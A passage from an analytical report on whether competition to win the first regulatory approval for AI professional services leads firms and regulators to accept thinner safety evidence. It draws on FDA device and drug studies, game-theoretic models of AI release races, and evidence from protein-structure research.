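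That second finding is uncertain. In the main version of her analysis, Stern estimates that new technology shortened reviews by 1.1 months, but the standard error is 5.6 months, so the data fit anything from a 12-month reduction to a 10-month delay. She shows that new categories bring delays of their own, but she can't rule out that new technology also causes delays.

Her explanation is that neither the firm nor the agency knows what a good application should contain. Drug companies mostly run the same three phases of trials, so an application for a new drug can follow an existing format. Device trials vary much more, and the FDA rarely states in advance how it will judge them. Acorn Cardiovascular, which made a device to shrink enlarged hearts, believed in 2002 that approval was close. The FDA then recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

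To test the explanation, Stern looked at nine heart-device codes for which the FDA eventually published its evaluation criteria. Firms that applied after publication got decisions about 6.1 months (41 percent) sooner. However, the sample contains only 64 devices, 15 of which came after the guidance, and the FDA may have published criteria when it was ready to work faster anyway. Stern partly addressed this second problem by comparing the devices with similar ones in codes without guidance. The evidence that clear criteria speed up reviews is fairly good, but the claim that unclear criteria explain most of the pioneer's delay is an inference from it.

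AI services are closer to devices than to drugs in this respect, since regulators have no standard test for most of them. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* applies Stern's distinction to makers of medical software in Europe and finds that a lack of knowledge can keep firms out of the market, especially startups. The delay could even protect patients if the regulator spends the extra months asking for better trials rather than arguing over the format of the application, because the pioneer would then end up with more safety evidence than its followers. Stern's data don't show how the FDA used the time.

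### Which firms can afford to go first

A delay is more dangerous for a firm that may run out of money. Among heart-device makers, small private companies with no larger parent made up 6.9 to 17.2 percent of pioneers and 14.3 to 23.0 percent of followers, depending on which of Stern's three definitions of such companies is used. The numbers are small, and under two of the definitions the difference is significant only at the 10 percent level, but other research is consistent with this pattern. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* argues that uncertainty about rules deters investment, particularly by smaller firms. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2023) found that when the FDA deregulated certain established types of device, innovation increased most among smaller firms and those with less regulatory experience.

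Small firms have a further disadvantage in Carpenter's model. The agency is less certain about a firm it hasn't dealt with before, so it waits longer. A familiar firm can get faster approval even if its safety record is somewhat below average. In a study of 766 drugs, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues attributed 30 to 55 percent of large firms' advantage in approval times to this familiarity. When a startup offers the first AI service in a profession, the regulator has to learn about both the service and the company. The startup is then a familiar firm when it applies for the next task, which is an advantage rivals can't copy.

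### What the pioneer teaches its rivals

Rivals can use much of what the first firm pays for. Once the regulator has decided which tests to require, the next applicant can run them from the start. If the regulator publishes the agreement, rivals can also read the conditions, the limits on use and perhaps the benchmarks. They can watch the launch for failures and avoid repeating them. Each later applicant still has to test its own system, but it wastes less money on evidence that the regulator will reject.

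Followers can benefit when a regulator publishes its criteria after the first reviews. The FDA published its criteria for drug-coated stents, small tubes that keep arteries open, in 2008. By then it had received applications for five of these stents and approved four. Later applicants benefited from written criteria that the earlier firms had not had during review.

Some evidence suggests that device companies value a rival's approval. Stern also studied the votes of 1,545 outside advisers at 110 FDA meetings on new products. Advisers with financial ties to industry were about 18 percent more likely to vote for a new device, and the effect came from those with ties to a competitor of the applicant. Stern suggests, on preliminary evidence, that these advisers may be helping to "pave the way" for the competitor's own product. Her simpler explanation is that people who are optimistic about medical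 technology may be more likely both to work with industry and to vote yes.

Yan found that drugs arriving within two years of the pioneer lost little market share, which strengthens the case for waiting. If the same holds for a profession's AI services, a firm could wait while the regulator learns from another firm's application, apply a year later and still win about as many customers. Yan studied drugs and Stern studied devices, so nobody has shown that both effects occur in one market.

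### When being first is worth the cost

The first approved firm comes out ahead when its profit from the period without approved rivals, plus any profit from a lasting lead, exceeds the extra cost of being approved first. This is more likely if customers find it hard to switch, rivals need a long time to follow, and the approval lasts long enough for the firm to benefit. Clear rules about what evidence is required lower the cost of the first approval, but they also let rivals follow sooner. The firm must also have enough money to survive a long review.

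In a hypothetical state that reserves personal tax advice for licensed accountants, a startup wants the first waiver for an AI tax adviser. Once the market is established, firms offering AI tax advisers will earn a combined profit of $20 million a year. Going first costs the startup $5 million more than going second, because of extra tests, legal fees and a longer review.

Suppose the regulator keeps the application confidential and publishes no criteria, so the nearest rival misses two filing seasons. The startup earns $3 million in each. Most of its customers come back because their past returns and receipts are stored in its system. Over the next five years, it holds 55 percent of the market and the rival holds 45 percent. That 10-point lead is similar in size to the one in biosimilars and is worth $2 million a year, or $10 million in total. The startup gains $16 million from being first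 and pays $5 million for it, so it is $11 million better off than if it had been second.

Now suppose the regulator publishes her test cases and pass mark on the day she approves the startup, and customers can move their records to another adviser in a few minutes. The rival is ready for the next filing season, and the two firms split the market evenly. The startup has earned $3 million from its one season alone in the market and paid $5 million for it, a net loss of $2 million. If accountants have to check every return that season, the $3 million may shrink to nothing. Because tax work is seasonal, a seven-month delay like the one Stern found could make the startup miss the season. Under these rules, each firm would prefer that the other applied first.

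## When a reward for being first makes firms test less

A firm can want the first approval very much and still test its service thoroughly. Skipping tests lets it launch sooner but makes it more likely to harm customers and have to pay for it. The second premise, that the reward makes firms hurry, holds only if the gain from being first outweighs that risk. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, worked out when the gain is large enough.

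The model has two identical firms and two periods. In period 1, each firm either releases its AI service untested or holds it back and tests it. An unsafe service always causes harm in the period it is released, so by the end of period 1 everyone knows whether an early service is safe. In period 2, a firm that released early withdraws its service if it proved unsafe and otherwise keeps it running. A firm that waited decides whether to release based on its own test result and what happened to its rival.

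In this model, a firm that releases early does no testing. Choi and colleagues therefore assume the third premise, that hurrying reduces the evidence, and their results are only about whether firms hurry.

Six quantities determine the outcome. The values in the last column are hypothetical. Profits and losses are multiples of what a firm with the whole market earns in one period from a safe service.

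| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Chance that a firm's service is unsafe | 0.2 |
| L | Liability a firm pays if it serves the whole market with an unsafe service | 5 |
| β | Share of unsafe services that the test catches | 1 (a perfect test) |
| ρ | How closely the safety of the two services is linked, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (both safe or both unsafe) | 0.5 |
| k | Share of the market the first mover keeps in period 2 if its rival joins | 0.6 to 0.8 |
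| δ | Weight of period 2 relative to period 1 | 1 |

When both firms release in the same period, they split the customers equally, and each bears half the liability it would have borne alone.

### What a firm gains by rushing

Take a firm with no rival and a perfect test. If it releases early, its expected profit in period 1 is

(1−λ) − λL = 0.8 − 1 = −0.2

In period 2, the firm expects to earn 0.8 whether it tested or released early. It therefore tests, because it expects 0.8 in total if it tests and 0.6 if it releases early.

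A rival gives it a reason to release early, because a firm that is already in the market keeps the larger share k when the other one joins. With a perfect test, this lead matters only if both services are safe, since an unsafe service will not be on the market in period 2. The chance that both are safe is

μ = (1−λ)² + ρλ(1−λ)

The term (1−λ)² is what the chance would be if the two services were unrelated, and the other term is what the link between them adds. In the example, μ is 0.64 + 0.08 = 0.72. An early firm then has k of the market in period 2 instead of half, so releasing early while the rival waits is worthwhile if

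(1−λ) − λL + δμ(k−½) > 0

If the rival also releases early, the firms share the customers in period 1, and each bears only half the expected loss. A firm that held back would be left with 1−k of the market instead of half, which is again a difference of k−½. Releasing early is then worthwhile if

½[(1−λ) − λL] + δμ(k−½) > 0

A firm will therefore rush for a smaller lead when its rival is rushing too. The table gives each firm's expected profit over both periods.

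| First mover's share k | Releases early, rival waits | Waits, rival releases early | Both release early | Both wait | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.456 | 0.224 | 0.34 | 0.44 | Both release early |
| 0.7 | 0.384 | 0.296 | 0.34 | 0.44 | Both early, or both wait |
| 0.6 | 0.312 | 0.368 | 0.34 | 0.44 | Both wait |

At k = 0.8, releasing early is better for a firm whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore rush, and each earns 0.34 instead of the 0.44 it could have earned. This is premature deployment, which means releasing before the date that would maximize the firms' joint profit. Because they release at the same time, neither firm gets the lead it rushed for. In period 1, an average of one customer in five uses an unsafe service. Perfect tests would have kept all of those services off the market.

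At k = 0.7, each firm does best by copying the other, so they test and earn 0.44 if both expect caution, but rush and earn only 0.34 if each expects the other to rush. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. A rumor that a rival is about to launch could start the race, and a believable sign that the rival is still testing could prevent it. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a similar situation: when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, firms would prefer to stop developing a technology if and only if their rivals stopped too.

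*Information Hazards in AI Races* models competitors who learn about each other's capabilities. Those who learn that they are far apart compete less, but those who learn that they are close may cut corners on safety to win.

### How large the lead must be

In the example, rushing is the only stable outcome if the first mover keeps more than about 78 percent of the market, and it can't be stable if the first mover keeps less than about 64 percent. McGeeney and colleagues projected a 9-to-12-point lead for first biosimilars, which would give the first mover only about 55 or 56 percent of a market with two firms. On that evidence, both firms in the example would test.

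But the result depends on how long the lead lasts. Suppose testing takes one year and the firms then compete for five. Ignoring discounting, δ is 5, and a 12-point lead is enough to make both firms rush. With a 9-point lead, rushing and waiting are both stable. A modest lead that lasts for years can therefore encourage rushing as much as a very large one that soon disappears. If rivals can catch up within a year or two, as early followers did in Yan's drug data, the incentive to rush is much weaker.

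Whether firms race also depends on the liability, L. If L is below 4 in the example, an untested release is profitable on average in period 1, so even a firm with no rivals would skip the test, and removing competition wouldn't protect anyone. If L is above 7.6 and the two periods have equal weight, no lead is large enough to make the firms rush. A race is possible only between these limits, where an early release loses money in the short run but a lead can recover the loss.

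Early release can hurt the firms and still benefit the public, because customers get a useful service sooner. If customers in the example gain as much from a safe service as the firm earns from it, early release brings firms and customers an expected 1.6 in period 1, and waiting is better for society only if the harm from an unsafe service exceeds 8. If the harm were 6, the rush would cost the firms money but leave society better off. Choi and colleagues show that when the two periods weigh equally and the possible harm is large enough, a rush that lowers joint profits is also bad for society. The harm may well be large enough for an AI service that can kill patients, but perhaps not for one that occasionally fills in a form incorrectly.

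### Services built on the same underlying model

Two AI prescribing services that look independent may run on the same general-purpose model. If that model is wrong about how a drug affects failing kidneys, both services may make the same mistake unless their makers have added checks that catch it. Choi and colleagues use ρ to represent this link. They point out that developers now adapt most leading language systems from a small set of models, so nearly all AI systems may inherit the same flaws. Each firm still writes its own instructions, chooses its own safeguards and connects the service to its own records, so ρ will usually be below 1.

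With perfect tests, shared flaws make a race more likely. A firm that thinks its own service is safe has more reason to think its rival's is safe too, so it expects to face that rival in period 2 and has more to gain from a lead.

At k = 0.8, the chance that both services are safe falls from 0.72 to 0.64 if they are unrelated. The lead is then worth 0.192, slightly less than the expected loss of 0.2 from being the only firm to release early. Rushing is no longer the only stable outcome, because the firms will also wait if each expects the other to. Even a weak link between the services, with ρ above about 0.17, makes rushing the only stable outcome again.

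Links between services raise the value of a lead only modestly when most services are safe. If a fifth of services are unsafe (λ = 0.2), a lead is worth a quarter more when services are perfectly linked than when they are unrelated. If half were unsafe, it would be worth twice as much. Shared models should therefore matter most for new and risky uses, where firms are least sure that their services work.

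### When firms wait for each other

Competition can also make firms too slow. If tests are weak, releasing a service may be the only good way to find out whether it is safe. A firm may then prefer to free-ride by waiting for a rival's release to reveal the risks instead of taking those risks itself.

Suppose two services are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe (ρ = 1). The chance that they are unsafe is 0.25, the test catches only 70 percent of unsafe services, and the first mover keeps 60 percent of the market. Liability and the weight of period 2 are the same as before. The expected profits are:

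| | Rival releases early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm releases early | 0.125 | −0.05 |
| Firm waits | 0.30 | 0.056 |

Each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does. If the rival releases early, the waiting firm learns for certain, at no expense, whether its own service is safe. But when both wait, each relies on the weak test and earns only 0.056. Together they would earn more than twice as much if at least one of them went first.

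A shared underlying model also contributes to this failure because it makes a rival's experience more informative. Its overall effect depends on how good the tests are. When tests are good, a firm learns little from its rival's release, so the shared model mainly raises the value of a lead. But the rival's record may be the best evidence available when tests are poor, and the shared model then gives each firm a reason to delay its release.

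Better tests don't necessarily make firms race less, either. Firms learn less from releasing early when tests are better, so they gain more by agreeing to wait, but they are still rewarded for having a lead. Choi and colleagues find that improving the test can make either failure more or less common, depending on the other values.

They also examine how the results change as the technology becomes riskier, setting liability equal to one period's profit and weighting the two periods equally. When the chance that a service is unsafe is a little over one half, firms tend to rush. As that chance rises, too few firms release early, and above about 73 percent none do, which is the right outcome at that level of risk. When the risk is below two thirds, a larger lead for the first mover can turn too little early release into too much.

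A firm may also wait in the hope that its rival's service will fail and leave it the whole market. This reason has nothing to do with learning, and it can apply when the two services are unrelated and the first mover gets no lasting lead.

Free-riding is probably less attractive in practice than in the model, where it always becomes clear in period 1 if a service is unsafe. Doctronic could renew prescriptions for 1,250 patients without seeing an error that kills one patient in 10,000. A rival that waited a year would learn about frequent failures but very little about rare ones. It would still learn what the regulator asked for, which may be worth more to it than what it learned about failures.

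### Earlier models of AI races

Most earlier models describe companies or countries racing to build the most powerful AI, so they fit professional services only loosely. In a well-known 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, developers choose how much safety to give up for speed. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains how such a race can get worse. One company spends less on safety and moves faster, which lowers its rivals' expected place in the race. The rivals cut their own safety spending to catch up, and the companies end in roughly the same order as before, with riskier products.

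Askell and colleagues write that first-mover advantages "do not always exist" and describe their analysis as one of more pessimistic scenarios. They also cite researchers who argue that the benefits of entering later often outweigh those of entering first. In the model from *AI Safety and Competition*, there is no race if the first mover has no lead. But Choi and colleagues assume that the first mover always keeps more than half the market, so they cannot show how often such a lead exists.

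Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, look at a different choice. Their developers go through many rounds of work, and in each round they either follow safety precautions or skip them and move s times faster. A developer that always skips them loses everything with probability p. Over time, developers copy those who do well. When the race is short and the final prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, there are three possible results:

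- If p is below 1 − 1/s, skipping precautions is what developers do and also what pays best for them as a group.
- If p is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), the group would do better with precautions, but its members drift toward skipping them.
- If p is above 1 − 1/(3s), the danger is so great that developers take precautions anyway.

If skipping precautions makes work 50 percent faster, the middle range runs from a 33 to a 78 percent risk. Han and colleagues conclude that regulating short races helps only in that range, and that below it regulation can do harm by slowing useful work. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues add that a regulator may not know the risk or the speed well enough to tell which range applies.

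That conclusion transfers badly to medicine or law, because the calculation counts only the developers' gains and losses. The 2019 paper gets the same result when setbacks spread to other developers in the race, but it does not count harm to patients or clients. No medical board would accept a one-in-four chance of a serious failure, yet that risk would fall in the range where skipping precautions is best for developers.

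The speed advantage is also an assumption. Han and colleagues turned to theory because data on the AI race are hard to get, and they use a 50 percent advantage to illustrate their results. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses the same figure in a two-player race where a safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5. If careful testing slows a firm by only a few weeks, the firm has much less to gain by skipping the tests.

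*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) presents a more pessimistic model of the race to build human-level AI, in which firms in a large enough market race even though they expect winning to leave them worse off. The firms in the worked example are better off, since each still expects a profit of 0.34 when both rush.

### From a race to release to a race to file

In *AI Safety and Competition*, each firm decides for itself whether to release, and the only penalty for a bad decision is the liability it pays afterwards. A firm that wants a waiver to renew prescriptions, however, has to satisfy a regulator first. The need for prior approval may be why the pharmaceutical industry, where speed is also valuable, has mostly avoided a race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have together raised the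 lowest level of safety a company can get away with.

If a regulator required the perfect test from the worked example, neither firm could release in period 1. Both would test, release in period 2 if they passed, and earn 0.44 each. Both firms would be better off, because neither would have to worry that the other was skipping the test.

Firms would still compete for the reward for being first, though, by trying to file their applications first. Generic drug firms did this to win the 180-day exclusivity given to the first one to challenge a patent. According to the FDA's *180-Day Exclusivity When Multiple ANDAs Are Submitted on the Same Day* (2003), applicants camped next to an agency building, in some cases for more than three weeks, until the owners banned the lines. The FDA decided that everyone who filed an acceptable application on the first possible day would share first place. It saw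 no public health reason to reward a company for filing minutes or seconds before another.

That race mostly wasted time and money. In most of these cases, the law fixed the earliest filing date years in advance, so companies could finish their studies and then wait in line. To qualify for first place, an application also had to be "substantially complete". Under the later rules in the FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions How GDUFA Affects Abbreviated New Drug Application ANDA Submissions*, the agency refuses a generic application with one major deficiency or ten minor ones. If the company fixes the application and files again, it counts as received on the new date, so a company that files too early can lose first place.

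These rules punish missing information. They are less useful against an application that contains everything the regulator asked for when she didn't ask for enough. Suppose a legal AI company with no rivals would test 500 cases before filing, because it wants to protect its reputation. With a rival close behind, it stops at the regulator's minimum. Using the 2 percent limit from the earlier table, and assuming no harm in any case, the race has these effects:

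| Regulator's minimum | Safety margin without a rival (500 cases) | Safety margin in a race (minimum only) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 cases | +1.40 points | +1.40 points |
| 250 cases | +1.40 points | +0.81 points |
| 100 cases | +1.40 points | −0.95 points |

With a minimum of 500, racing to be first does not reduce the evidence a firm submits. With a minimum of 250, a racing firm submits less evidence, but still enough. With a minimum of 100, it leaves out evidence that the regulator needed and would have received from an unhurried applicant.

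A vague requirement is riskier still, because a hurried firm will try to guess the least the regulator would accept. A firm that files with too few cases loses almost nothing if it can add more later and keep its place. It loses more if the reward depends on the date of approval, because answering each of the regulator's questions takes time. Even when the number of cases is fixed, a firm can collect them faster by choosing simple ones or giving reviewers less time for each, without changing the total.

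How much a firm tests before it files may also depend on whether it can see its rivals. Bai (2022), in *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, studies two firms that can pay for information about a risky launch before committing to it. Neither can see what the other has learned or whether it has already launched. A firm on its own would investigate whenever it was unsure, but with a hidden rival, each extra day of investigation increases the risk of arriving second. When both firms start out fairly optimistic, there is an equilibrium in which they decide immediately whether to launch or give up, without investigating. This remains possible even if the information is free, because a firm that investigates could still be overtaken.

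More pessimistic firms do investigate for a while, since each thinks its rival is also unlikely to launch soon, but they become more inclined to stop investigating as good signs accumulate. If AI companies behave this way, the ones most confident in their services are the most likely to cut testing short. Bai contrasts this with a model by Bobtcheff and colleagues in which firms can see each other launch. There, a firm that sees no launch may suspect that its rival found a problem and quietly left, so it investigates more. A regulator who keeps applications secret could therefore make a race worse, although neither model includes a regulator or measures harm to customers.

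A short application doesn't prove that a firm was racing a rival, however. *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas* models a firm that runs costly experiments in public and decides after each whether to continue, submit the product or abandon it. In the model, firms with the best private information and the best early results tend to submit first. A pioneer may therefore bring fewer cases than later applicants because its service works well and the early tests made that clear. To tell such a firm from one that feared being overtaken, a regulator would need to know how much testing the firm had planned before it heard about its rival.

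## Whether hurry thins the evidence and whether regulators prevent it

Firms seldom disclose how much testing they skipped because a rival was close. Scientists who race to publish leave better records, at least in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, with dates for the work and standard measures of its quality. Economists can use these records to check the third premise by testing whether people who hurry do worse work.

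### What racing does to scientific work

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 protein structures, each the first deposited for its protein. They expected scientists to race hardest for the proteins that would bring the most citations, so they predicted each protein's citations from what was known about it in advance. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. Their quality index combines the level of detail in the experimental data, the fit between the model and data held back for checking, and the number of implausible bond angles.

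University and industry scientists raced each other on about 10 percent of the promising proteins and 6 percent of the unpromising ones. They finished the promising ones about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Important proteins might be harder to work on, but when Hill and Stein controlled for protein size, a good predictor of difficulty, the effect shrank by only a tenth. They also looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to map as many protein shapes as possible. These groups have little reason to race, and they publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the quality of their structures should have fallen just as steeply for promising proteins, but it fell less than half as much. Hill and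 Stein attribute the difference to competition, which by their estimate shortened the work by just over four months and lowered quality by about 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average structure down to roughly the 34th percentile.

The estimate assumes that any hidden difficulty affects both kinds of team equally. It could also be too low, because the genomics groups may care a little about being first. Overall, this is good evidence that racing lowers quality when no regulator sets a minimum.

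It is less clear that people race by dropping checks. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. The expected time to finish was 17 months among those who read that a rival was unlikely and 11 months among those who read that a rival was very likely. Yet the second group's score for planned quality checks was only 3.4 percent lower. For the most important checks, such as repeating the main experiment, the drop was between 5 and 10 percent. Some respondents may have been reluctant to admit that they would skip checks. Others may have planned to work longer hours or do the same checks faster, which has its own risks. In AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine trial, some volunteers received half doses by mistake, an error that Hill and Stein think probably came from extreme time pressure. The error made scientists trust the results less, even though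 the trial had plenty of participants.

Some kinds of speed don't lower quality. The genomics groups took 0.6 years on average to get from raw data to a deposited structure, against 1.7 years for everyone else, and their structures scored slightly better on all three measures. They worked on simpler proteins, but they also saved time by rarely writing papers. Similarly, an AI company that files early because it has a good lawyer or adapted the forms from another state hasn't lost any safety evidence.

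The reward for winning these races was fairly modest. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that winners got more attention, but teams beaten to a result were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, so scientists evidently hurry even when second place is worth a good deal.

Hill and Stein expect similar results wherever people agree on which projects are valuable, coming second carries a real penalty, and quality improves steadily with time. Their survey of 8,237 researchers suggests that these conditions hold in much of science, since competition shortened the planned work in every field they asked about. First approvals for AI services probably meet the first condition, and they meet the second if being first brings an advantage. The third is doubtful, because a firm can collect more cases by finding more users as well as by waiting. A popular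 service might handle 250 prescription renewals in a week, while an unknown one needs months. Long follow-up still takes time, however many users a firm has, because it must wait a year to learn how its patients are doing after a year.

Other scientists eventually produced better versions of the same structures, which closed about three quarters of the quality gap, though Hill and Stein estimate that this repeat work cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion. But better tests by a later applicant would not help patients whom a pioneer's AI service had already harmed.

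### Drugs that reach patients early

Olson (2013), in *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag*, counted adverse reactions reported in the first two years after approval for new drugs that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2004. Drugs that patients abroad had used for longer before the US launch had fewer reported reactions. Foreign use had already revealed some of the risks that clinical trials often miss, such as rare side effects, drug interactions, and reactions in children or elderly people.

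By contrast, Olson also found that drugs launched first in the US, which no foreign patients had used, had fewer reports of serious reactions than drugs launched first abroad. The coefficients are about −0.54 for less novel drugs and −0.53 for novel ones. If she used the standard model for counts, each means roughly 40 percent fewer reports, other things being equal. Olson suggests that a first launch in the US may be a sign of a strong application. The similar coefficients count against another explanation, that companies chose the US for drugs that closely resembled existing ones, because the effect should then have been weaker for novel drugs.

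A drug that launches early therefore lacks one source of safety evidence, but it may be a better drug. Olson's results show what early patients contribute to the evidence but little about racing, because she didn't measure whether companies shortened their trials to beat a rival. For AI services, her results suggest that a state that waits a year after another state's launch will learn something if someone in the first state records the harms.

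Reviewers can hurry too. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which in return aims to decide on each application by a set date. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2008) that the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the two months before a deadline as for other drugs. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

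As the deadline approaches, the agency probably approves drugs that it would otherwise have studied for another month or two. Another possible explanation is that difficult applications take until the deadline, and those drugs would have caused problems anyway. But difficult applications should also be common among those that miss the deadline, and Carpenter's team found fewer problems with those drugs.

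The FDA disputed the result. Its own figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved just before the deadline, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. The researchers rechecked their data and stood by their finding. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) later showed that decisions pile up before deadlines and again linked time pressure to safety problems. *Time Enough for Safety* (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli) challenged that analysis. The evidence that deadlines change when the FDA decides is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make its decisions worse.

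A research brief from the Cato Institute (2021) found a similar pattern where there was no official deadline, with agencies screening drugs less strictly at the end of the month and the end of the year. The brief proposes a "holding tank", in which some drugs approved during busy periods get a second review before the approval becomes final. If the finding is right, a regulator can let weak evidence through even when no firm is racing.

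### Recalls of AI medical devices

The closest data on AI products come from *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 paper in JAMA Health Forum that covers 950 AI devices the FDA had authorized by late 2024. Sixty of these devices were later recalled, with 182 recalls in total, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorization, and they mainly involved devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation, meaning tests with patients or patient data.

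This is consistent with firms hurrying to market and skipping tests, but the study doesn't separate racing from other causes or measure whether a device's maker had a close rival. Many faults would show up in the first year even without a race, because that is when many hospitals first use the device. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90 percent of the recalls. Investors may have pushed those companies to launch early, but big companies also sell more devices, so there are more users to find faults.

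The recalls are more relevant to the fourth premise, that regulators let thin evidence through. Most of these devices reached the market because their makers showed substantial equivalence to an existing product, which often requires no clinical trial. A firm could therefore skip clinical validation without breaking any rule, whether or not it was in a hurry. To find the effect of racing, researchers would have to compare makers that had a rival close behind with makers that didn't, using devices of the same type and with similar sales.

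### How an evidence requirement produces tests

A regulator who refuses weak applications can make firms test more than they otherwise would. In the 2009 model by Carpenter and colleagues, neither the firm nor the regulator knows exactly how good a product is, but the firm knows more. The firm can run up to two tests before applying, and everyone sees the results. The regulator approves the product if its estimated quality is high enough.

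In a hypothetical example, suppose each firm's existing knowledge is equivalent to ten trials. The strong firm's product succeeded in four and the weak firm's in three, so the firms estimate their products' quality at 0.40 and 0.30. Each new test counts as one more trial, and the regulator's pass mark is 0.41.

| Test results | Strong firm's estimate | Weak firm's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 0.40 | 0.30 |
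| One success | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| One success, one failure | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Two successes | 0.50 | 0.42 |

Without a regulator, neither firm would test, because each test costs money and in this model a firm earns something from its product whatever its quality. The regulator won't approve either product untested, so each firm must test or give up. She sees the new tests but not the ten earlier trials. After a single success, she can't tell whether the right estimate is 0.45 or 0.36, so she may hold out for a second.

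In the model, the firm and the regulator disagree only about how good a product needs to be, but this disagreement is enough to produce evidence that would not otherwise exist. The model has only one firm, so there is no race, but a firm with a rival would have to meet the same approval threshold.

Heart stents show how much evidence a stricter requirement can produce. From 2004 to 2013, the period Grennan and Town (2020) studied in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, a stent maker had to show that its product was safe before selling it in the EU. Before selling it in the US, the maker also had to show that the stent was effective, which often took a large randomized trial.

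| | Stents sold only in the EU | Stents approved in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a published trial | 20% | 85% |
| Average patients in a published trial | 280 | 1,313 |
| Highest plausible rate of a harm that no patient suffered | 1.07% | 0.23% |

The last row applies the rule of three to the average trial. The extra patients added about nine months to the trials, and European doctors could use a stent an average of ten months before American doctors. They also had 39 stents to choose from, compared with 11 in the United States.

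Grennan and Town used monthly hospital data to see whether the additional evidence was worth the delay. While a stent was in a US trial, its use in European hospitals rose and became steadier, as if doctors there were learning from the American results. Stents that were not in US trials showed neither change. The quality of both groups was similarly uncertain at the start, so the trials probably caused the difference.

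In their economic model, the US testing requirement was statistically indistinguishable from the one that would bring the greatest total benefit to patients and firms. The EU would have gained 3 to 7 percent by requiring more testing, with trials at least 16 or 17 months longer. These figures depend on the model and concern tests of effectiveness. Both regions required proof of safety, so the comparison can't show what happens when a regulator relaxes a safety standard.

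Grennan and Town also found that European hospitals learned practically nothing about stents from ordinary use, because nobody systematically recorded which patients received which stent and how they fared. A regulator who approves an AI service on thin evidence and plans to learn from its customers could have the same problem. Good records could bring a large gain. In the most favorable case Grennan and Town considered, where use after approval was as informative as a trial and cost nothing extra, the total benefit rose by 15 to 18 percent.

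### When deregulation made devices safer

Rogers found that loosening a requirement can improve safety. He compared types of medical device that the FDA moved to a lower risk class with similar types that it didn't move. After a move from Class II to Class I, makers only had to register and no longer had to show that a new device was equivalent to an existing one. Reports of harm then fell, the number of new firms entering these markets tripled, and the prices of procedures that used the devices dropped by a quarter. Some rates of harm rose when the FDA moved types from Class III, which requires clinical trials, to Class II, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

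He argues that safety improved because patients could now sue. FDA approval shielded makers from many lawsuits over defective devices, and they lost that protection when their devices moved to Class I. Their patents also began to mention safety more often. Two further results support this explanation. Safety improved most among large firms, which have the most to lose in court, whereas a small firm can go bankrupt and avoid paying the full damages. Safety hardly changed in a later round of deregulation, where makers had no such protection to lose.

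Rogers's result is strong evidence against the assumption that fewer tests before approval always mean more harm. The main weakness of the design is that the FDA chose which device types to deregulate, but this is less serious because the timing was hard to predict and the two groups of devices had followed similar trends beforehand. Rogers mostly counted reports per device type without adjusting for how often doctors used the devices, but the result held for a smaller group where he could adjust.

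After deregulation, the FDA received no new safety evidence before a Class I device went on sale, yet patients were safer. A race to be first could likewise shrink the safety margins of AI services without causing more harm, if fear of lawsuits kept firms careful.

However, these were established products whose risks the FDA knew from years of use, and it moved device types to Class I partly because they had produced few reports of harm. The first AI service in a profession has no such record, and its maker may be a startup that could not pay a large court award. Liability is therefore likely to be a weaker safeguard when the pioneer is small, unless it carries enough insurance. A sandbox waiver can at least leave liability in place. Doctronic's agreement with Utah suspends enforcement of licensing rules for a year and waives no other laws, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's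 *Learning from Utah’s AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026), so an injured patient could presumably still sue.

### When the regulator also wants to be first

So far, the regulator has had nothing to gain from an early approval. Stern found, for example, that the FDA took longer to review the first device of each kind. Governments that set up AI programs often have different aims. Utah gave its AI office a mandate to experiment and the power to waive rules, an arrangement the Foundation for American Innovation praises for bypassing the professions' lobbyists. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) observes that EU countries hope to attract AI businesses, and help their own, by opening sandboxes early.

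In the testing example, a regulator like this would set a lower pass mark because she values the approval itself. At any mark below 0.30, she would approve both the strong firm and the weak one without a test, so neither would have a reason to run one. Even an honest and careful regulator could do this if she counted the publicity or the new jobs as a benefit of approval.

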